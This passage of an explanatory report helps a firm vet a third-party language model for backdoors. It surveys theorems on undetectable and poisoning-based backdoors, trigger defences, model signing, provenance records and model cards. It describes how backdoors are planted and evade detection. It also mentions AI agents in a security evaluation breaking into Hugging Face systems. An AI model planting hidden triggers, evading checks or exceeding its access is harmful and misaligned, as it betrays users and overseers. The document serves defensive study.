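The researchers conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk. This is a fair warning about guarantees, but they proved only that some backdoors are undetectable. The Microsoft scanner, for example, found most of the fixed-output backdoors in its test.

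Osier's model is also outside the classes that the white-box theorem covers. The theorem's networks keep their random first layer as the trainer drew it, but Osier's model has many layers, and training adjusts its weights after the random start. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They do prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual method of training, leaves it unchanged. But a reviewer who tried to fine-tune such a model would presumably notice that the training had no effect.

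The triggers also differ. The theorems cover backdoors triggered by slight numerical changes to any input, whereas a backdoor in a coding agent might respond to a phrase, a date or the subject of the code. Each setting would need a separate proof.

Draguns and colleagues (2024), whose work Kaneko (2026) discusses in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, wrote cryptographic components directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They aimed to build a backdoor that even a white-box defender could not activate without the secret. A defender who cannot activate a backdoor may still be able to detect it, so this work doesn't extend the 2022 white-box theorem to transformers. But it does make cryptographic backdoors harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of one-layer classifiers.

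If the theorem's assumptions hold, no seller can truthfully promise Marlpit an efficient scanner that detects every backdoor in every neural network, because the scanner would also have to work on the networks in the theorem. A seller could still promise to detect certain kinds of backdoor in certain models.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A runtime detector has an easier task than a scanner because it judges a particular input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models in the game are functions that output yes or no, and they come from a class, *F*, that both players know.

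1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function *f* from *F*.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger, *x*\*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*. It must give the wrong answer on *x*\* and differ from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and must say which. She can read the function's full description.

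The defender has a chance because the trigger in the second step is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger in advance could make the original and backdoored functions mirror images of each other, and the defender could not tell which was which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of *F*, which measures how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in *F* can assign every possible combination of yes and no. Rules of the form "yes if the bill is above a certain amount" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule gives yes for the smaller of two bills and no for the larger.

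Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) · ε)), where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects and Θ means "up to a constant factor". She wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(*F*). For a VC dimension of 100, a backdoor that affects one input in a million would be easy to catch, but one that affects one in a hundred might leave her with only even odds. Rarer triggers are easier to catch here, though harder to find by testing, because the defender already has the input and a function that changes its answer at one isolated point has to be unusual for its class.

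The defender relearns the function. She labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer for the input in question. The sample probably misses the few inputs that the attacker changed, so the new function probably lacks the backdoor. She repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the majority answer differs from the suspect function's.

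The general version of this method takes far too long to run on large problems. The researchers therefore asked what an efficient defender could do, and found three things:

- If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, an efficient defence exists.
- The reverse is not always true. In a theoretical model where programs can consult a random function, the researchers found a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.
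- No efficient defence exists for the class of all Boolean circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The latter is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled copy came from.

For decision trees, defence can take less computation than learning. A decision tree produces its output by applying a series of yes/no tests to the input, and a random input has about a one in a million chance of following a particular path of 20 tests. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore tends to be at the end of a long path. The defender counts the tests applied to the input and raises an alarm if there are too many. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

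Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer. Detectors that read a language model's activations have the same aim but no comparable proof.

The result for circuits counts against general-purpose detectors, since a large enough neural network can compute anything a circuit can. Even with white-box access and the trigger itself, an efficient defender would have almost no better than a 50% chance of success. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled circuits, but they consider it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense.

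The positive results assume a random trigger, which limits their use to Marlpit because a real attacker can choose the trigger, for example from Marlpit's billing code. The negative result still applies, since an attacker who can choose the trigger can do at least as well as one who can't.

Christiano and colleagues also note that information about how a function was made could change the outcome. In their circuit example, a defender could easily find the trigger with one secret number that the attacker used to build the functions, but recovering that number from the finished function is infeasible. They suggest studying games in which the defender knows more about how the function was constructed, and they mention access to the training process and data as a possible advantage.

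### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, try to remove backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose a model calculates water bills, and the correct rule is £20 plus £2 per cubic metre. An attacker has corrupted the answer for a customer who uses 50 cubic metres. The defender asks about two random amounts instead of 50, say 12 and 31, and gets £44 and £82. The straight line through those points gives the correct bill of £120 at 50. One of her random amounts might also have a corrupted answer, so she repeats this with other pairs and takes the median estimate.

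The defender needs to know that the correct rule is a straight line, but not which line it is or whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues extended the idea to linear functions of *n* variables. Their method chooses pairs of random points that lie on a line with the input of interest, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed. The attacker therefore can't make most of the queries return corrupted answers.

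The number of queries doesn't depend on *n*, and the method needs no new correctly labelled data, whereas learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples proportional to *n*. However, the method loses precision. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the basic version needs the model's answers to be accurate to within δ/20*n* on most inputs. A version for polynomials loses more precision.

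These methods clean one answer at a time. Another method produces an entire clean model when the inputs are lists of yes/no values and the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a combination of patterns that each have a substantial effect. Shallow decision trees are an example. The cleaned model is almost the same whatever backdoor the attacker planted.

These guarantees all depend on two main conditions. First, the suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a modest random sample. Second, the correct answers must have the required mathematical structure, and the inputs must be uniformly distributed. In general, the defender has to assume this second condition. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can work efficiently for every problem. If the correct answers follow no pattern, answers on other inputs give the defender no information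 about the input she cares about, and she might as well train a new model.

Writing billing software is neither a linear function nor a shallow decision tree. Many different programs can correctly fulfill the same request, and there is no obvious way to combine programs written for random requests into one that fulfills the request at hand. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could eventually work on real models. For now, Marlpit can't use their techniques to clean Osier's model.

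### What poisoning can install, a defender can learn

Someone who poisons a language model's training data has to rely on training to teach the backdoored function, whereas the attackers in the cryptographic proofs can write it directly. Kaneko uses this restriction to show that an important class of poisoning attacks can't produce a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct.

A trigger rule, *V*, determines which inputs are triggers. It might cover one phrase, a writing style or an unlimited number of different texts. The attacker uses this rule to label inputs in the poisoned training set, pairing triggers with the payload and other inputs with normal answers. Kaneko's proof requires that the rule affect training only through these labels, so the training program, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on it. The training inputs must also come from the same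 distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor.

The argument then takes five steps:

1. The attacker trains a model on *m* labelled examples, using an efficient training program.
2. If the attack succeeds, the model produces the payload on most new triggers and on few other inputs.
3. Anyone can now classify a new input by running the model and checking for the payload. Training followed by this check is therefore an algorithm that learns *V* from *m* examples.
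4. A defender who has *m* labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same algorithm and expect the same accuracy.
5. If no efficient algorithm can learn *V*, then this kind of poisoning can't install it, because a successful attack would be such an algorithm.

If the model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and produces the payload on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the learned rule has an error rate of at most

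ε₁ · Pr[*V* = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[*V* = 0].

If 2% of triggers are missed and 1% of inputs without a trigger cause false activations, the error is 1.5% when the two kinds of input are equally common. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the input, a defender who sees everything the model reads can see it too. If the key is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels, and the same argument applies.

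The proof is short and hard to fault, but it is unclear how many real attacks meet its conditions. Fine-tuning on triggers paired with a payload fits them well. Poisoned web documents that later affect an agent's replies fit less well, because the documents may look very different from the prompts the agent receives.

Kaneko also tested the argument on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each test, the attacker fine-tuned a model to produce a fixed hostile phrase in response to triggers. The defender got the same number of labelled examples and fine-tuned the same base model to answer whether an input was a trigger. This differs slightly from the proof, in which the defender repeats the attacker's training exactly.

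The first experiment used lists of 16 numbers. The trigger depended on the number in one secret position in the easy version, and on a secret combination of all 16 in the hard version. Another experiment used three published types of trigger, based on sentence structure, writing style and statistical patterns of words. The table gives the results with 10,000 triggers in the training set. The first two rows show the range over the four models, and the other rows show averages. Accuracy counts triggers and other inputs equally, so guessing scores 50%.

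| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret combination of 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical word pattern | 90% | 88% |

Either both players succeeded or both failed, as the proof predicts. With the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones, so they had only memorised the examples. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for full cryptographic security, but the rule was hard to learn through the usual way of training neural networks, which a poisoning attacker relies on.

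Kaneko then made the rule more complicated by increasing the number of particular strings that had to appear together from one to ten. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the one before, and recorded the smallest that brought the error down to 5%. The attacker and the defender typically needed the same sample size or sizes one step apart.

### The missing examples

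Kaneko's proof removes a computational barrier to reconstructing a trigger rule, but it assumes that the defender starts with inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Marlpit's reviewer has no triggers and doesn't know whether any exist, so the proof doesn't solve the reviewer's earlier problem of finding one. Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from detecting a backdoor, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour, and that white-box access alone doesn't provide representative examples.

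One experiment tried to obtain the labels from the backdoored model. It used Piccolo, a trigger inversion method, to propose possible triggers, then ran the model on them and recorded whether the payload appeared. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. Rules with three to eight strings needed about one step more data. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach the target error even with 10,000 examples.

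This narrows the gap somewhat, but like other trigger inversion methods, the search started from a known payload, which the reviewer doesn't have.

Kaneko's result would help Marlpit more after an incident, when the command log could supply the payload and a triggering input, but one input isn't enough. In the experiment with one secret position, defenders with 100 triggers scored between 51% and 59%, and even those with 1,000 scored only between 67% and 79%. A fixed phrase should be easier to learn than the secret-position rule. The reviewer could also make more examples by varying the logged input in an isolated container and checking which versions still produced the payload. She could then train a filter to recognise the general rule, so that an attacker couldn't evade it just by rewording the original trigger.

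### Six ways for a trigger rule to reach a model

Kaneko lists six channels through which information about a trigger rule can reach a model. The table shows which of them could support a rule that the attacker can use but an efficient defender can't reconstruct.

| Channel | Can it carry cryptographic hardness? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | No | A training program that installs the rule also learns it |
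| Training inputs optimised against the rule | Possibly | The proof doesn't cover them, but Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves hardness this way |
| Random numbers used in training | Yes, in some models | The white-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues uses this channel |
| Direct changes to the weights | Yes | The black-box theorem and the work by Draguns and colleagues use this channel |
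| A secret in the input | No | A defender who sees the whole input can read the secret |
| An outside service | Yes | The rule stays on a machine that the defender can't inspect |

A backdoor isn't always hard to detect, even when it uses a channel that can make detection cryptographically hard. The weight edit that Zeng and colleagues demonstrated used the fourth channel, but it stood out in a comparison with the unmodified model.

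Marlpit can deal with two of the channels itself by blocking outside services in its sandbox and logging everything the model reads, including system prompts. But Marlpit can't tell from Osier's file whether someone chose the random numbers maliciously, optimised the training inputs or edited the weights afterwards, all of which would have happened while Osier and the laboratory were making the model.

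Provenance records could therefore do more than name a supplier. Suppose trustworthy records established that the weights came from the declared training run, that nobody had edited them since, and that the attacker could not have chosen the random numbers. If Marlpit also blocked outside services, any backdoor would have to come from the training data. If it came only through the labels, Kaneko's result would apply, and no cryptographic barrier would stop a defender from learning the trigger rule. The data would even contain the attacker's labelled examples, although nobody would have marked them as the attacker's.

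That argument is an inference from Kaneko's result, which doesn't deal with provenance records. It implies that the remaining detection problem would be easier in principle, but the reviewer might still be unable to solve it with today's tools. She would still have to find the poisoned examples or a first trigger, and optimised training inputs would remain a possible exception. The records would also have to cover more than code and data. In the 2022 white-box attack, the code and data were exactly as declared and the attacker changed only the random numbers, so a record that left out those numbers would not reveal the change.

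## Checking that the file is the one that was released

A provenance record helps Marlpit's reviewer only if it describes the file she has. With a cryptographic signature, she can reliably check that her copy is bit-for-bit identical to one that a particular party signed. The signature can't establish whether the model was free of backdoors when that party signed it.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

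A cryptographic hash function computes a file's hash, a fingerprint that reveals whether the file has been swapped. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal characters, for a file of any length. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a file with the expected hash can be treated as the expected file.

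But the reviewer needs a trustworthy source for the expected hash. Anyone who can replace a file on a web page can probably replace the hash printed next to it. Digital signatures deal with this by using a pair of keys. Osier keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one:

signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = true or false

Forging a signature without the private key is computationally infeasible, so if the check succeeds, the reviewer knows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message. She still needs to confirm that the key belongs to Osier.

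A transparency log is a public list of signing events, designed so that its operator can't secretly alter old entries. The log's software hashes every entry, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Altering an old entry would change the root, and independent monitors who had saved earlier roots would notice. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion entries takes about 30 hashes, one for each round of pairing.

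Sigstore, an open-source signing system, combines certificates and a transparency log with OpenID Connect, a standard for logging in through an existing account (*Sentry*, 2025). The developer logs in, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to the account, and the log records the signature. Osier would have no long-term key to protect, but an attacker who took over the account could sign as Osier. The log would record that signature, so Osier's staff could spot it if they were watching the log.

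### Checking a release step by step

A model usually consists of several files, and someone could change its behaviour by altering the configuration without touching the weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a common format for signing the files together, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so one signature can cover the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.

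If Osier signs its release in this way, the reviewer has four steps to follow:

1. Find out which key or account Osier signs with, from a source other than the model's page on the hub.
2. Verify the signature on the manifest against that identity.
3. Hash every downloaded file and compare the results with the manifest, treating missing or unlisted files as a failure.
4. Record the hashes, the signer's identity, the date and the result, then repeat the comparison whenever Marlpit deploys the model.

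The first step, establishing whose signature to expect, is the easiest to get wrong. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, May 2026) described a repository that impersonated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its description word for word. It reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated that number. The repository delivered ordinary malware rather than backdoored weights. But the attackers could have signed every file with their own key, and the check would have succeeded for a reviewer who took the expected identity from their page.

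Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, argues that newer signing systems have given up on solving the problem of distributing public keys. Sigstore reduces the problem to knowing the right account name. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to enter the claimed identity and the login provider, so the user still has to find out which identity and provider are correct.

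NVIDIA's procedure has a similar weak point. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download the model, its signature and the certificate for checking the signature from the same catalogue service. An attacker who controlled the whole service could replace all three. A customer who had saved the certificate earlier, or confirmed it by another route, would notice the replacement.

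### Adoption in 2026

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it calls itself the first major hub to do so. The signature identifies the publisher, who may not have trained the model. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. OpenSSF reports integrating the signing format into Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets.

Fewer users seem to check signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026) found that some developers had adopted signing, but that users still had to check signatures manually when downloading models. The closest it found to an automatic check was a Sigstore add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines. Before a program that uses a model starts, the add-on verifies the model's signature, but only if an administrator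 has labelled the program for checking. Red Hat includes the add-on in a commercial product.

A five-person firm like Osier may not digitally sign anything. The reviewer could then hash her download and ask Osier to confirm the hash by phone or in the contract. This doesn't scale well, but a matching hash would rule out a swap on the hub.

Hubs can be compromised too. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security evaluation broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models or datasets, but did not explain how the company had checked the models. It made a stronger claim about the company's own container images and software packages, saying that the company had verified them as clean.

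Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises a fuller report from 27 July. The agents had obtained write permissions, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. That finding concerns the company's own code and doesn't establish whether the models it hosts were changed. Users with a hash or signature from before the intrusion can check their models without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

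### An edit after signing and a backdoor before it

Suppose Osier signs its model, and somebody with access to the hub's storage later edits seven neurons, as Zeng and colleagues did in their demonstration. The weights file now has a different hash, so it doesn't match the manifest. If the attacker updates the manifest to match, Osier's signature on it no longer verifies. If the attacker signs the new manifest with another key, the signer is not Osier. The attack succeeds only if the attacker can sign as Osier or the reviewer skips one of these checks.

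Now suppose the backdoor was already in the model on Monday morning because Osier had fine-tuned it on poisoned examples. Osier signs the file in good faith, and every later check succeeds. According to Google (2025), the purpose of signing is to verify that an application uses "exactly the model that was created by the developers". The signature does verify this, even if the developers unknowingly created a model with a backdoor.

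The signature would still help after somebody discovered the backdoor. It would show that the tampered weights came from Osier's signing account rather than from a later swap on the hub, so investigators could concentrate on what happened before Monday. Anyone with an exact copy of the tampered weights could recognise it by its hash.

### Quantized copies, merges and adapters

If Marlpit's engineers quantize Osier's model, they change nearly all the stored numbers and therefore the hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that quantization, fine-tuning and pruning (removing some of the weights) each require new hashes and a new signature. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this problem in quantized models a "verifiability gap".

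To close the gap, whoever carries out each step has to sign a statement that identifies the files that went in and the files that came out. In-toto is a framework for making such statements about software, and it uses hashes to link them. For Osier's model, the chain would look like this:

| Step | Input | Output | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The laboratory's data | Base model A | The laboratory |
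| Fine-tuning and merging | A and Osier's examples | Model B | Osier |
| Quantization | B | Model C | Marlpit |

The reviewer verifies each signature and checks that each input model has the same hash as the previous step's output. If Osier signed only model B and left out the statement about its inputs, the reviewer could trace C back to Osier's release but would have only Osier's word that B was made from A.

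Marlpit can do some of these steps itself instead of relying on a stranger. If the only quantized copy on the hub comes from an unknown account, Marlpit can quantize Osier's signed file. If Osier publishes its adapter separately, Marlpit can merge it. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat because Marlpit would need Osier's data and full training settings.

An adapter can be kept separate from the base model. A check on the base file would then pass even if an unsigned adapter had changed the model's behaviour, so the manifest for the deployed system has to include the adapter as well as the base model.

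SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the process that produces such records. Its lowest build level requires only that a record exist. At higher levels, the build service signs the record, and the developer has less opportunity to falsify it. SLSA was designed for software, where the build turns source code into a program. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) argue that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook where a model's data came from and how the model changed over time.

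### Testing a claimed base model

When Osier supplies no signed statement about its base, the reviewer can test the claim statistically. A lineage test asks whether two sets of weights are more alike than two independent training runs would make them. A simple measure is the cosine similarity between matching tables of weights:

cos(*W*ᴼ, *W*ᴸ) = Σ *W*ᴼ*W*ᴸ / (‖*W*ᴼ‖ ‖*W*ᴸ‖)

*W*ᴼ is a table from Osier's model, *W*ᴸ is the same table from the laboratory's model, and the sum runs over all the entries. The similarity between two unrelated tables of 16.8 million random numbers centred on zero would typically be within about 0.0002 of zero. The similarity between a table before and after a short fine-tune is usually close to 1.

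Trained weights aren't purely random, so the reviewer needs a better baseline than zero. The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, and in two independent training runs neuron 57 of one model has no special relationship with neuron 57 of the other. She can therefore shuffle the neurons in one model, recalculate the similarity, and repeat this *N* times. If *k* of the shuffled versions match the other model at least as well as the original order does, the p-value is

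*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *N*).

If none of 999 shuffles matches as well as the original, *p* is 0.001, meaning that independently trained models would produce a result this extreme only once in a thousand tests. The test also works on a quantized copy after the tester converts its weights back to ordinary precision, because rounding preserves most of the similarity.

A successful test would support Osier's claim that its model descends from the laboratory's, but it wouldn't rule out an undeclared step in between. If Osier had started from a stranger's fine-tune of the laboratory's model, its weights would still resemble the laboratory's. If the reviewer had the stranger's model, *W*ˢ, she could compare how Osier's model and the stranger's each differ from the laboratory's by calculating cos(*W*ᴼ − *W*ᴸ, *W*ˢ − *W*ᴸ). A high value would suggest that Osier had inherited the stranger's changes,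 although two fine-tunes on similar data might also move the weights in similar directions.

A lineage test mainly helps her determine whether the laboratory's release is a suitable reference model for the comparisons she might run when scanning Osier's weights. It can't distinguish a clean fine-tune from a poisoned one.

### What an AIBOM lists and who vouches for it

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) puts these claims into a machine-readable list. The two main standards are CycloneDX and SPDX, which both began as formats for listing the components of ordinary software. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extended CycloneDX with fields for the model's hash, its training data sources, its runtime settings and the container it ran in. The paper's wider scheme also covers hardware, the people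 responsible, and arrangements for monitoring and retraining.

A signature on an AIBOM shows who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since. The entries themselves may rest on very different evidence, as a list from Osier would show:

| Entry | Who would normally vouch for it | How Marlpit could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Osier | Hash the file |
| Base model | Osier | Run a lineage test against the laboratory's release |
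| Training data | Osier | Compare hashes, if Osier shares the data |
| Software versions | Osier, or a tool that recorded them | Inspect the container, if Osier supplies it |
| Training settings and random seeds | Osier | Repeat the training |
| Intended use and limits | Osier | Compare with its own tests |

Generating an AIBOM automatically doesn't necessarily make it better evidence. ALOHA, for example, generates AIBOMs for models on Hugging Face from the information uploaded with them. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) object in *AIBoMGen* that ALOHA doesn't observe training, so it can't detect a substituted file or an unreported step. If Osier's page omitted a dataset, the generated AIBOM would probably omit it too.

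### Letting the training platform sign

Vandendriessche and colleagues built AIBoMGen, a system in which the training platform produces the record. A developer submits a dataset, a model and training settings through a restricted interface, but can't run any other code on the training machines. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting AIBOM and in-toto record with its own key. A buyer can then check the files against the record without relying on the developer's description of the training.

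On a computer with one consumer graphics card, the researchers found that creating the record took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. But they trained small models, and larger files take longer to hash. Osier's 8B model would occupy about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, so a machine that hashed one gigabyte a second would need 16 seconds for the weights alone, which is still negligible compared with the time it takes to fine-tune them.

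The prototype's restrictions are a bigger obstacle. It supports only classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) on tables and images, using workflows approved in advance, so Osier couldn't have used it to fine-tune a language model. The paper says AIBoMGen reliably detects unauthorised changes to files, but its security evaluation is a reasoned analysis of types of attack and gives no detection rates.

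If Osier did have a suitable platform, the platform's signature would prevent Osier from secretly editing the weights between training and signing. Marlpit would instead have to trust the platform's operator and the security of its signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service. They also acknowledge that a valid but poisoned dataset would pass, because the platform doesn't judge the quality or purpose of the data. The platform would still record the hash of the poisoned examples, so an auditor who later obtained them could at least confirm that they were the ones Osier had used.

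### An admission gate

Records have little effect if engineers can deploy a model whose records no one has checked. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that every model, adapter and dataset must pass before it enters a company's training or production systems. The gate's software checks each file's format, signatures and in-toto records, scans it for malicious code, then allows, quarantines or blocks it and logs the reasons. The gate also limits what an admitted model can do, for example by restricting its network access.

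The claims it checks include the versions of the data and code, the software environment, the training settings and hashes of the random seeds. Including the seeds is useful because Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box attack tampers only with the random numbers. But a seed's hash only commits the developer to producing that seed later, and doesn't show that the developer chose it fairly.

Tan and colleagues have published a design but no test results. In their worked example, the gate quarantines a model from a public hub because it has no signing identity and uses a format that can run code when loaded. The gate also lists what the supplier would have to fix. The overhead is still unknown, but they plan to measure delay, false alarms and the work that quarantined files create for staff.

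Tan and colleagues also plan to test backdoored models and to measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's rules responds. This could make the gate look better at catching backdoors than it is. An unsigned backdoored model would count as covered because the gate quarantined it, but the gate would also quarantine an unsigned clean model. Tan and colleagues say that integrity checks can't rule out backdoors. If Osier supplied a complete set of signed claims, the gate would probably admit its model whether or not the training examples were poisoned.

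### Models reached only through an interface

If Marlpit rented Osier's model through an API, the reviewer would have no file to hash. She could still run a substitution test, which compares the API's answers with those of a reference copy on her own machine.

Suppose the reference copy answers "yes" to a particular question 70% of the time and the API's model does so 60% of the time. About 170 replies from the API would give her an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. For longer answers, she can collect a set *A* from the API and a set *B* from the reference copy, choose a measure of similarity *k* between two texts, and calculate

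*D* = average *k* within *A* + average *k* within *B* − 2 × average *k* between *A* and *B*.

If both sets of answers come from the same model, *D* should be close to zero. To find out how large *D* could get by chance, she repeatedly mixes the answers together, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates *D*.

A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, because the provider may have added a hidden system prompt, quantized the model or used different sampling settings. A match is also limited evidence, because a backdoored version might only lower the 70% figure to 69.9% when the trigger is absent. She would then need about 1.6 million replies to have the same chance of noticing the change. A dishonest provider could also send requests it suspects are tests to the genuine model and other requests to a different one.

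For a closed model, she has no reference copy. She can save a set of answers when Marlpit first approves the service and compare later answers with them. The comparison may reveal that the provider has changed the model, but it can't show that the first version was clean.

Hardware attestation can give stronger evidence about which model is answering. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. The processor hashes the program as it loads, and the program hashes the model's weights. The processor then signs a report containing these hashes with a key certified by the manufacturer. The report should also include a fresh random number from the customer, so that the provider can't reuse an old report. It should include the encryption key for the connection as well, because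 otherwise the customer could receive a genuine report about one machine while another answered her requests.

Atlas, a research system, uses Intel's version of this technology to record training and inference (running the finished model) and to produce attestations for customers. Vandendriessche and colleagues caution that such systems need special hardware and assume that the protected area is almost perfectly secure, although researchers have repeatedly found that Intel's designs can leak information.

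With an open-weight model, Marlpit could compare the hash in the report with the hash of its own copy. A closed provider could publish the hash without publishing the weights, so customers could confirm that the model hadn't changed since they tested it. Marlpit's contract could also require the provider to announce a new hash before switching models, giving the reviewer time to repeat her tests.

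## What model cards and disclosures say, and what they leave out

Marlpit's reviewer can match hashes to establish which file she has, but to find out what went into it, she mostly has to rely on what the laboratory and Osier have written about their models. These documents can help her work out where a backdoor might have come from. They are weak evidence that a model has none, because a developer may not know about a backdoor or may choose not to disclose it.

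### What model cards and datasheets are for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model. They were responding to failures that people had discovered only after models were in use. Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial face-recognition systems didn't detect her face, and she and others later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. A good average score can hide such differences, so the card's main purpose is to report results separately for different groups of people and different conditions.

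The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. A backdoor causes failures on a small share of inputs, which an average conceals, so in principle a developer could report results for triggered inputs separately. But developers choose what to report separately from factors they already suspect affect performance, such as age, skin type or the camera, so they can't include a trigger they don't know about.

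Mitchell and colleagues expect model cards to give much less detail about training data than about test results. They warn that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", in which case the developer can describe how the data is distributed over the relevant factors. They also say that a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) describes the companion document for data, the datasheet, which is modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. The people who make a dataset answer a list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and how they will distribute and maintain it.

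Several of the questions happen to be relevant to poisoning. One is whether the dataset depends on outside resources such as websites, and whether anyone guarantees that they will stay the same. A truthful "no" about the guarantee would have pointed to the problem of lapsed web addresses, which Carlini and colleagues warned about in 2023. Another is who collected the data, including contractors and crowdworkers, which helps a reader judge how many people could have tampered with it. A third is whether the makers kept the raw data, which an auditor would need.

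The dataset's makers write the answers, however, and Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not meant as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition", or for tracking provenance or versions. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few questions about security. These might prompt a careful team to notice a weak point, but readers would still have to trust the team's answers.

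### Claims, evidence and outside checks

A statement in a model card can be a bare claim, a claim with evidence, or a claim that an outsider has checked. Suppose Osier writes that it removed all suspicious examples from its training data. If it publishes nothing else, that is a bare claim. If it also publishes its filtering program and a count of the examples it removed, the reviewer can judge whether the filter was any good. If an independent auditor obtains the data, reruns the filter and gets the same count, the reviewer no longer has to take Osier's word that the filter ran, but she still doesn't know whether it caught every suspicious example.

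*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. Twelve companies published the results of capability tests, but only two published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

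Outsiders can estimate how much a model's training data overlaps with test questions only if the data is public. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) searched the training data of the open model OLMo 2 for questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. They found exact matches for 24% of the questions, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. These are rough estimates, because some questions are so generic that a match means little, and the search missed copies with different formatting.

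The researchers could run this search because they had the exam questions. Someone looking for poisoned examples in the same data wouldn't know what text to search for.

### Reading Osier's card

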